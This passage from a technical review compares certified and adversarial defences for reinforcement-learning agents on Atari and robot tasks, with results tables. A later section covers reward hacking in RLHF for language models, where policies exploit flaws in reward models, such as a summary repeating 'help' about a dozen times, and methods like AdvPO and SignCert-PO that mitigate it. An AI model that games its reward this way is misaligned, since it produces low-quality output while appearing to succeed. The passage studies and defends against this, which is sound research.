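The agents played worse than their averages suggest. In Pong, none of the four scored above −20.8. In Freeway, all four scored 22.2, and the three with robust training kept roughly that score under attack. They probably repeated one action whatever the screen showed, since always moving forward earns points in Freeway. A Freeway score of 22.2 adds 0.22 to the average, so an agent with an average of about 0.2 has usually failed in both other games.

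Part of the damage in Pong comes from a σ well above the 0.01 to 0.03 that suited most of Wu and colleagues' agents. A lower σ would have done less damage but given smaller certificates. Sun and colleagues also say that earlier work added noise only after training, but Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise. The results therefore don't test policy smoothing as its designers used it.

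PPO agents on simulated robots tolerated noise better. Noise with σ = 0.2 reduced an ordinary PPO agent's average clean reward on Walker2d and Hopper from 0.87 to 0.78. But the agent's lowest average reward under attack rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of the Q-network

S-DQN leaves the Q-network alone and trains a second network, the denoiser D, to clean each frame first. The denoiser follows DnCNN, a design for removing normal noise from images. Training works as follows:

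1. Start with a Q-network that has finished training, and keep its weights fixed.
2. At each step of the game, add noise to the frame, pass it through D, and usually take the action with the highest Q-value. Occasionally take a random action instead.
3. Store the true frame, the action, the reward and the true next frame in the replay memory.
4. Draw a batch from the memory, add new noise to each frame s to get s̃, and update D to reduce the loss

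L = λ₁ · ‖D(s̃) − s‖₂² / N + λ₂ · H( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s̃), a) ).

Here N is the number of pixels, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and H is the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

The first term measures how well D restores the frame, but it weights every pixel equally. If the ball in Pong covers four of 7,056 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5, erasing it adds only 0.00014 to this term, whereas leaving all the noise in the frame adds 0.01. The second term penalises erasing the ball if doing so changes the Q-value. Its target uses the true next frame, so the denoiser in effect learns to produce frames for which the fixed Q-network outputs the same Q-values as for clean frames.

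No step searches for a harmful observation. In use, S-DQN cleans each noisy copy of the frame before the vote.

Without the denoiser, the same training failed, and the agent scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner. This may be because S-DQN trains for only 300,000 frames. *CAMP in the Odyssey* also trained DQN agents directly on noisy frames, in one-round Pong and Freeway with σ up to 0.1, but for 10 million steps.

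More noise generally protects the agent better but lowers its reward when there is no attack. In Freeway, S-DQN with noise of σ = 0.05 scored 33.6 without an attack and 6.8 under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. With σ = 0.15, it scored 26.4 without an attack and 25.2 under the same attack.

### Attacks that account for the noise

Ordinary PGD can make a smoothed agent look more robust than it is, because the attack follows the gradient at the noiseless observation, while the agent acts only on noisy copies of that observation. The attack should instead follow the average gradient over the noisy copies.

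The one-pixel example from earlier shows the difference. The harm is

h(x) = max(0, x) + 3 · max(0, −x − 0.5),

which is flat at x = −0.25, so ordinary PGD has no slope to follow there. With σ = 0.5, about 31 per cent of noisy copies land where the slope is 1, and another 31 per cent where it is −3. The average slope is −0.62, which leads the search towards the larger hill.

Sun and colleagues' noise-aware attack, S-PGD, adds fresh noise to the observation before computing each gradient, so over several steps the search roughly follows the average gradient. The next table gives S-DQN's scores under both attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

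| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Noise-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD lowered the reward by 24 per cent on average, and noise-aware PGD by 62 per cent. The Freeway agent would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with ordinary PGD.

Accounting for the noise also strengthened PA-AD, the attack in which a trained director picks a target action for a gradient search, raising its average damage from 48 to 55 per cent. In Freeway, it still did less harm than noise-aware PGD, leaving the policy with a score of 13.0, so neither attack reliably finds the worst case. Using several noise draws for each gradient might strengthen both attacks.

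For S-PPO, the noise-aware attacks were no better than the ordinary ones. This may be because a robot's policy network, which has few inputs, changes more gradually than an Atari Q-network, so the gradient at the centre of the noise distribution is already close to the average gradient.

### Rewards on Atari

The next table gives normalised rewards under PGD, in its noise-aware form for the smoothed agents. The column headings are ℓ∞ budgets.

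| Agent | Clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| RADIAL-RL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| S-DQN, ordinary Q-network | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| S-DQN, trained against S-PGD | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| S-DQN, RADIAL-RL Q-network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Without any worst-case training, S-DQN had a lower average reward than RADIAL-RL at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 and a higher one from 0.03 upward. The results differed widely between games. At 0.03, S-DQN scored 20.2 in Pong and RADIAL-RL scored −20.2, but in RoadRunner S-DQN scored 0 and RADIAL-RL scored 15,500.

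The range of budgets in the table favours smoothing, because Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents for a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, and the smallest budget in the table is two and a half times as large. RADIAL-RL might have done better at 0.03 if it had been trained with that budget, although larger budgets make its bounds looser. The scores are averages over only five games, so small differences between agents mean little.

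The two best agents both use worst-case computation. One trains its denoiser on the results of a gradient search, and the other puts the denoiser in front of a Q-network already trained with RADIAL-RL. Sun and colleagues report that S-DQN earned 2.70 times the reward of the best earlier robust agent under PA-AD, but this figure is for S-DQN combined with RADIAL-RL. With an ordinary Q-network, the ratio is 1.78.

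A Q-network trained with the penalty also works well as a base for smoothing. In RoadRunner, this combination scored 27,160 at a budget of 0.05, about twice the score of smoothing combined with RADIAL-RL.

### S-PPO: medians during training

PPO tolerates noise well enough that S-PPO needs no denoiser. The policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the action, and S-PPO smooths both:

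1. At each step in the simulator, make several noisy copies of the state and run the policy network on all of them.
2. For each part of the action, take the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations. Draw the action from the normal distribution with these two values.
3. After collecting a batch, update the value function and estimate the advantages as in ordinary PPO.
4. Make new noisy copies of each state in the batch, and compute the medians again. Use them to work out how probable the smoothed policy now makes each recorded action, and apply PPO's clipped update to that probability.

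PPO therefore improves the policy that the agent will use. When deployed, the agent takes the median of the means instead of drawing a random action.

Steps 1 and 4 can be added to other robust training methods. Sun and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times and tested the median agent with four attacks, two of which train an adversary. Each table cell gives the average clean reward on Walker2d and Hopper, then the average reward under the most harmful attack. Rewards are scaled so that the highest in each robot's tests is 1.

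| Base method | Without smoothing | With S-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.23 |
| Penalty, SGLD | 0.80 / 0.27 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| RADIAL-RL | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.26 |
| WocaR-RL | 0.89 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| ATLA | 0.83 / 0.18 | 0.99 / 0.45 |
| PA-ATLA | 0.72 / 0.21 | 0.94 / 0.23 |

S-PPO raised the reward under attack for every base method and the clean reward for all but WocaR-RL. On its own, S-PPO reached only 0.23 under attack, compared with 0.27 for the SGLD penalty. The two together reached 0.60, the best result in the table, but the combination still requires a gradient search at each state during training, in addition to the noisy copies.

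The small gap between S-PPO alone and the penalty alone depends on how the figures are averaged. Each figure in the table is for the attack that did the most harm on average across both robots. If the worst attack is chosen separately for each robot, S-PPO's figure is still 0.23 and the penalty's is 0.22, so the two are effectively tied. The combination still has a large advantage over both.

Further tests on Humanoid show that one attack can greatly change how robust a policy appears. S-PPO without any other robust training earned 6,956 with no attack and at least 4,620 under three of the attacks, but only 265 under PA-AD.

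Training with noise also improves the guarantees on total reward. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.002 at every step, the guaranteed median score in Pong was 17 for S-DQN with an ordinary Q-network and −21 for all the agents that received noise only after training.

### Comparing training times

Sun and colleagues report that S-DQN takes about 12 hours to train, compared with 17 for RADIAL-RL and 40 for the penalty, but only the S-DQN figure leaves out ordinary DQN training. Zhang and colleagues needed 15 hours for that, so S-DQN would take about 27 hours from scratch, which is slower than RADIAL-RL but still faster than the penalty. S-DQN with a RADIAL-RL Q-network would take about 29 hours.

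The hardware may also differ. The 17- and 40-hour figures match those in the original papers, so Sun and colleagues may have taken them from there instead of rerunning the training.

S-DQN's training time is short because it trains for only 300,000 frames, while the penalty method trains for 6 million. Dividing the training hours by the frames gives 0.144 seconds per frame for S-DQN and 0.024 for the penalty method, so S-DQN took six times as long per frame, even though the penalty method runs a ten-step search.

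S-DQN is probably slow because of its denoiser. The usual DnCNN denoiser has 17 layers that process the frame at full resolution, and it needs several hundred times as many multiplications as a typical Atari Q-network. A smaller denoiser could make S-DQN much faster if it removed the noise well enough.

### The running cost

A worst-case search stops when training ends, but a smoothed agent needs its samples at every decision. In the earlier PPO example, a new search for each minibatch required about 2.0 × 10⁸ extra gradient evaluations on Hopper or Walker2d. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each evaluation equals three forward passes, and avoiding the search saves

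3 × 2.0 × 10⁸ = 6.0 × 10⁸ forward passes.

An agent that uses 100 samples makes 99 extra forward passes per decision. It uses up the saving after

6.0 × 10⁸ / 99 ≈ 6 million decisions.

At 100 decisions per second, one robot uses up the saving in about 17 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 robots uses it up in about a minute. With only one search per iteration, the saving would last for about 600,000 decisions.

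This calculation overstates the saving because it leaves out the noisy copies that S-PPO uses during training. With ten copies of each state, the forward passes in the policy updates alone would cancel a third of the saving.

Using fewer samples when running the policy makes a large difference. The next table shows the effect on time per decision and clean reward for agents without other robust training.

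| Samples | Pong: seconds | Pong: reward | Walker2d: seconds | Walker2d: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1154 | 21.0 | 0.0094 | 4,552 |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 20.6 | 0.0026 | 4,442 |
| 5 | 0.0092 | 20.4 | 0.0022 | 4,593 |
| 1 | 0.0042 | 18.2 | 0.0019 | 4,654 |

Five samples were enough for a high clean reward in both tasks. With five samples per decision, the computation saved in training in the PPO example would be used up after 150 million decisions, or about 17 days at 100 decisions per second. But five samples are too few to certify anything at 95 per cent confidence with Hoeffding's inequality, even if they all agree, so the designer would have to certify selected states separately with more samples.

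(The Pong score in Sun and colleagues' main results is 20.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which matches the test with five samples, not the one with 100. The Atari rewards under attack may therefore also come from five samples, whereas the certified radii use 100.)

The delay depends on the hardware as well as the amount of computation. On Walker2d, 100 samples took five times as long as one, because a graphics processor can run a small network on many noisy copies of the input at once. In Pong, 100 samples took 27 times as long as one. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames per second has 0.067 seconds per decision, so S-DQN could act in time using 10 samples but not 100.

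On Atari, the saving in training time is also smaller. S-DQN takes about 13 hours less to train than a policy trained with the penalty, if both totals include ordinary training. With 100 samples, the extra time per decision cancels this saving after about 420,000 decisions, or roughly 170 full games of Pong. S-DQN saves no training time compared with RADIAL-RL.

### Training for a larger guarantee

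Policy smoothing needs little extra computation at run time because it draws noise only once per decision. The usual way to prepare an agent is to add the same noise during training, but this doesn't directly increase the guaranteed reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* adds a training loss meant to increase it directly, without searching for attacks.

The method, CAMP, relies on the fact that an attack is less likely to change an action that is well ahead of the others. For a noisy observation s̃, let a₁ and a₂ be the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values. CAMP penalises

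max(0, η − [Q(s̃, a₁) − Q(s̃, a₂)]),

where η is the range of Q-values in the current batch. The penalty applies only when a second network, the reference network, also rates a₁ above a₂.

The reference network is necessary because widening the gap pushes the Q-values away from the returns they are supposed to predict. The reference network learns from noisy observations with the ordinary DQN loss. The main network instead learns to match the reference network's preferences between actions while the penalty widens the gap. In Atari games, the reference network trains for 10 million steps, then the main network starts as a copy of it and trains for another million.

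In a version of Cart-pole with five frames per observation, CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward at σ = 0.4 for total ℓ2 budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also gave clearly better guarantees in a driving simulation, but the gains on Atari were smaller. CAMP works only with discrete actions.

The penalty didn't remove the most vulnerable states. Over 10,000 games of Cart-pole, the smallest gap between the top two Q-values was 0 for agents trained with noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. A gap that small gives almost no protection, so CAMP's better guarantees must come from more typical states.

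CAMP roughly doubled the training time in most tasks, although it needs no search:

| Task | Noise alone | CAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, one frame | 0.47 hours | 0.98 hours |
| Driving | 7.0 hours | 13.8 hours |
| One-round Pong | 12.7 hours | 27.9 hours |
| Freeway | 14.6 hours | 29.8 hours |
| BankHeist | 19.6 hours | 20.1 hours |

The Atari figures may overstate what CAMP itself requires, because they include time spent testing agents during training. For the plotted training curves, the reference network was tested every 100,000 steps and the main network every 1,000 steps, with 100 games per test. On that schedule, the main network would play 100,000 test games. In one-round Pong, those games would take about 10 million steps in total, the same number used to train the reference network.

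### Smoothing in training but not in use

An agent that uses noise only in training needs no extra computation when it runs. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* takes this approach with four agents that share one PPO policy and cross an 8 × 8 grid to separate goals. Each agent observes only the 5 × 5 cells around it.

The first stage, Adv-PPO, replaces 30 per cent of the observations in each minibatch with attacked ones. The attacks target a frozen copy of the ordinary policy, because attacking the current policy made that policy almost deterministic within a few iterations, and it stopped exploring. The loss also includes the penalty on changes in the policy, with a five-step PGD search, and a similar penalty for a single draw of random noise. The designer keeps the version of the policy that did best under attack during training, not the one with the highest clean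 reward.

The second stage adds MACER, a method from image classification that increases the certified radius. It makes four noisy copies of each observation, estimates the radius R from the policy's choices on them, and penalises max(0, 0.2 − R). The penalty excludes states where the vote over the noisy copies differs from the policy's choice on the clean observation. The penalty's weight has to be small, since a large weight again made the policy stop exploring.

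(The printed loss estimates R by counting actions, and counts give no gradient. The program presumably uses average action probabilities, as the original MACER does.)

The agents then act on their observations without added noise. The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals across 21 settings, each an attack or sensor fault at a given strength.

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst case |
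|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The gain from the second stage may not come from smoothing. That stage also raised the share of attacked observations from 30 to 40 per cent and rewarded exploration more strongly, and there was no comparison run that made these changes without MACER. The average certified radius, which MACER is meant to increase, rose only from 0.139 to 0.141.

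An ℓ2 radius of 0.141 doesn't protect the unsmoothed policy the agents use. Smoothing that policy with σ = 0.1 lowered its success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent. The radius would also cover an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.016 on the 75 numbers in each observation, while the gradient attacks used budgets of up to 0.3.

Training a separate policy for a large radius gave worse results. This policy was trained on states that an Adv-PPO policy had visited, and its average radius rose to 0.207. But only 57.5 per cent of agents reached their goals without an attack, and only 0.8 per cent did in the worst case. When the policy controlled the agents, they entered states that were missing from its training data. MACER avoids this problem when it trains on the states that the current policy visits.

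The worst-case figures also depend heavily on the choice of attack. A single FGSM step with a budget of 0.20 reduced ordinary PPO's success to 2.5 per cent, but ten-step PGD with the same budget left it at 72.5 per cent, even in the worst of five random starts. Both attacks are designed to change the agents' actions, not to keep them from their goals, so a more thorough search does not necessarily lower success further. Under PGD with a budget of 0.30, success was 42.5 per cent for ordinary PPO, 68.3 per cent for Adv-PPO and 75.8 per cent with MACER.

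## Perturbation sets in reinforcement learning for language models

A language model can also be a reinforcement-learning agent, with the prompt as its observation and its response as its action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give preferred responses higher scores. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, it scores some poor responses too highly, and training makes those responses more likely. The score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, a problem called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically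 exaggerated text among the results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a summary of a post about dating repeats the word "help" about a dozen times.

This can be written as a worst-case problem in which the perturbation set contains reward models instead of observations:

max over π, min over r ∈ R, of E[ r(x, y) ],

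where x is the prompt, y is the response and R is a set of reward models close to the learned one. A gradient search over all the parameters of a reward model at every update would take a great deal of computation, but for some sets R a formula gives the minimum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over each response's reward. An adversary may change the distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence from the original. The worst case is then

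−β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

which has the same form as the risk-averse objective in the section on total reward. If the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and β = 1, the formula gives 1.57 instead of the mean of 2. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also derives a closed form for the adversary's choice of reward.

### AdvPO: one pessimistic reward model for all responses

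Most reward models end in a linear layer. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of features e(x, y), and the reward is φ · e(x, y) for some weights φ. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the features fixed and let only the weights vary. Their method, AdvPO, considers every φ in a confidence region around the learned weights φ̂:

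(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ B, with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum runs over every response in the reward model's training data, and λ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features and M is diagonal, with entries of 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The weight on the first feature can then move by at most 0.1√B, while the weight on the rarer second feature can move by up to √B.

Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of some reference responses, such as those that people preferred. The lowest value of g · φ in the region is

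g · φ̂ − √( B · gᵀM⁻¹g ).

The policy is therefore penalized for differing from the references in ways that the training data rarely covered. The same φ applies to all responses, so unusual features that point in opposite directions cancel out. The total penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties computed separately for each response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic to produce a good policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty, but measures a feature's familiarity against the model's responses before reinforcement learning.

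The confidence region is less reliable than its name suggests, because the theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice the designer picks B from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by trial. M is also computed from the features of single responses, although a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, the data would contain no information about the weight on length, but M would still indicate little uncertainty about that weight.

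GPT-4 compared the responses in pairs, and three people decided the cases where it called a tie or its choice changed with the order of the responses. On summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), AdvPO beat PPO on 75 per cent of prompts and lost on 18 per cent. Much of this gain comes from the reference responses, since AdvPO won 55 per cent and lost 39 per cent against a version of PPO that also used them. With only 100 prompts, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

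### SignCert-PO: a radius for each response

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which a designer who downloads a finished reward model may not have. Sign-certified policy optimization (SignCert-PO), the method of Ono and colleagues, needs only the reward model and the responses it scores during policy training.

SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes K responses to each prompt, and the advantage Aⱼ of response j is its reward minus the group's average reward. If an error in the reward model turns a negative advantage positive, training reinforces a response it should discourage. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how far the reward model's parameters would have to move to change the sign of Aⱼ.

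If every parameter can move, the distance is roughly |Aⱼ| divided by the length of the gradient of Aⱼ. Computing it takes a separate gradient through the whole reward model for each response, whereas ordinary training needs only the gradient summed over a batch. In preliminary tests, the separate gradients quickly used up the available memory and were infeasible for larger reward models.

SignCert-PO therefore perturbs only the final linear layer, where the reward is w · h + b and h stands for the response's features. Changing w by δ changes the advantage by δ · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. The most harmful δ of a given length points along hⱼ − h̄ or directly against it, so the sign can't change within the radius

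Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖₂.

The method then assumes that w is wrong by up to ε, in whichever direction is worst for the response in question. This multiplies the advantage by a weight:

ρⱼ = 1 − ε/Δⱼ.

In this example, there are three responses with two features each, w = (2, 0.25), b = 0 and ε = 0.5. The average features are (1.5, 2) and the average reward is 3.5.

| Response | Features | Reward | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
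|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (1.5, 6) | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.64 | −2.25 |

Response 2 is above average only because of its second feature, say repetition, which has a small weight of 0.25. Lowering that weight to 0 removes the advantage, so the radius is 0.25. Ordinary training would make response 2 more likely, but SignCert-PO makes it less likely.

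The radius takes its name from randomized smoothing, which gives the same value here. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to w leaves the sign of Aⱼ unchanged with probability p = Φ(Δⱼ/σ), so the smoothing formula σΦ⁻¹(p) equals Δⱼ exactly. For response 2 with σ = 0.25, p is 84 per cent and the radius is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Because the advantage is linear in w, one division gives the radius without any search or sampling.

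The radius is exact only for changes to the last layer. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, it is never smaller than the radius for all parameters, so a smaller change elsewhere in the reward model could flip the sign. The last-layer radius still ranks responses fairly well by how stable their signs are. Its rank correlation with how often the sign survived random noise in the whole model was 0.72. But a stable sign can also be wrong if the reward model reliably rewards something that people dislike.

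SignCert-PO also reverses the updates of some doubtful responses instead of only reducing their influence. It gives a negative weight to every response with a radius below ε, and sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, between 10 and 50 per cent, is reversed. This share would be the same even if the reward model were perfect. The reversal is abrupt for responses that are close to average. With ε = 0.5 and a distance of 4, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −1.99, and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 1.99.

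### Win rates and running time

To measure reward hacking, Ono and colleagues used a stronger "gold" model in place of human judgement. This model labels the pairs that train the reward model and later evaluates the finished policy. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's response above a reference response on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models, and their sizes are given in billions of parameters. The ensemble method trains three reward models and penalises disagreement between them. BSPO discourages responses unlike those the policy was already likely to give.

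| Method | TL;DR: Pythia 1B | TL;DR: Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR: Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR: Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm: Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm: Qwen 3B | Seconds per step, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 7.54 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 7.48 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 9.92 |
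| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 | 10.93 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 7.47 |

SignCert-PO adds almost no time per step, because the reward model computes the features anyway. AdvPO takes 45 per cent longer than Dr.GRPO.

SignCert-PO clearly improved quality for Pythia 1B and for the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm. With Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, it did slightly worse than Dr.GRPO and much worse than BSPO. With Qwen 3B on TL;DR, its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

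Even for Pythia 1B, simpler methods achieve much of the gain. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8 per cent before it collapsed to 21.0, so stopping training then would have recovered most of the difference. A version of SignCert-PO that ignores the features and uses only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 per cent.

The result also depends on the share of reversed updates. For Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20 per cent when the share was 10 per cent, and 60 per cent when the share was 40 per cent. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the gold model's results on the evaluation prompts, and a designer without a gold model would have to tune another way. More preference data doesn't always help. With 2.3 million pairs, where the reward model had begun to overfit, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at every share tested, though these were single runs.

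AdvPO's adversary uses a single worst-case reward model for all responses. Ono and colleagues object that this pushes all responses in the same direction, so it can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. But the adversary in their own method, SignCert-PO, may use a different reward model for each response, even if no single model could be that wrong about all of them. SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all six tests, which favours separate adversaries, but Ono and colleagues had to write their own version of AdvPO, and the methods also differ in their perturbation sets.

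### SafeMed-R1: attacks on medical images

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the agent's observations. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers questions about medical images. The data contain 88,995 image-question pairs from eight kinds of imaging, such as X-ray and MRI.

Training has two stages, and both include a five-step PGD search. In supervised training, the search looks for a perturbation that makes the correct response less likely. In the GRPO stage, it looks for one that lowers the expected reward, and the model then writes its group of responses to the perturbed image. The second search is harder because the reward depends on text the model hasn't written yet. Estimating the gradient of the expected reward normally requires sampled responses, but the published algorithm samples them only after the search and doesn't specify how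 to estimate the gradient without them.

The reward comes from a text model that scores the written reasoning and is not given the image. A perturbation can lower this score without making the answer wrong.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Direct" models had only supervised training, while "reasoning" models were also trained with GRPO and write out their reasoning before answering.

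| Model | Clean images | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| Ordinary training, direct | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary training, reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| SafeMed-R1, direct | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| SafeMed-R1, reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 56 to 59 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3. But supervised training had already produced almost all of the gain. The reasoning model scored only 2.2 points higher than the direct one, and the two started from different versions of the base model, so the difference may not come from adversarial reinforcement learning at all. The tests used only PGD attacks on images, and the paper doesn't give the attack budget.

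Adversarial training took 192 hours for each kind of imaging, compared with 144 for ordinary training, on 16 H200 graphics processors. In the GRPO stage, memory use rose from 121 to 138 of the 143 gigabytes on each processor. (The paper presents the hours as elapsed time, but 16 of these processors at full power would use about 30,000 kilowatt-hours over the reported total of 2,688 hours. The paper reports 4,300, so the hours may be summed over processors.)

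Pramana and colleagues state as a theorem that adversarial GRPO converges to a robust local optimum and that the worst-case reward rises with every update. They give no proof, and their supporting argument has a gap. Clipping keeps updates small, but each update improves the policy only against the perturbation that PGD found for the old policy. If one perturbation leaves a reward of 0.2 and another leaves 0.3, an update could raise the first to 0.5 and lower the second to 0.1, which would reduce the worst-case reward from 0.2 to 0.1. Li and colleagues' convergence result for worst-case policy training, by contrast, includes a term for the error of the inner search.

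**Certification.** The abstract also claims certified robustness through randomized smoothing when the model is in use. Smoothing would take a vote over the model's final answers. This is sound in principle because the answers form a fixed list of labels, but the certificate would cover only the answer, not the reasoning. The paper reports no noise level, number of samples, certified radius or certified accuracy, and it acknowledges that certification still requires a lot of computation for large models.

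The model was also not trained on noisy images, so smoothing may lower its accuracy, as it did for the Atari agents that received noise only after training. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per certificate for images. With that many samples and up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per response, a single question could require about 100 million tokens. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how to certify generated text by sorting each response into a class, such as harmful or harmless. They find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough with little loss in the certified radius, which would reduce the total to between 100,000 and 1 million tokens per question.
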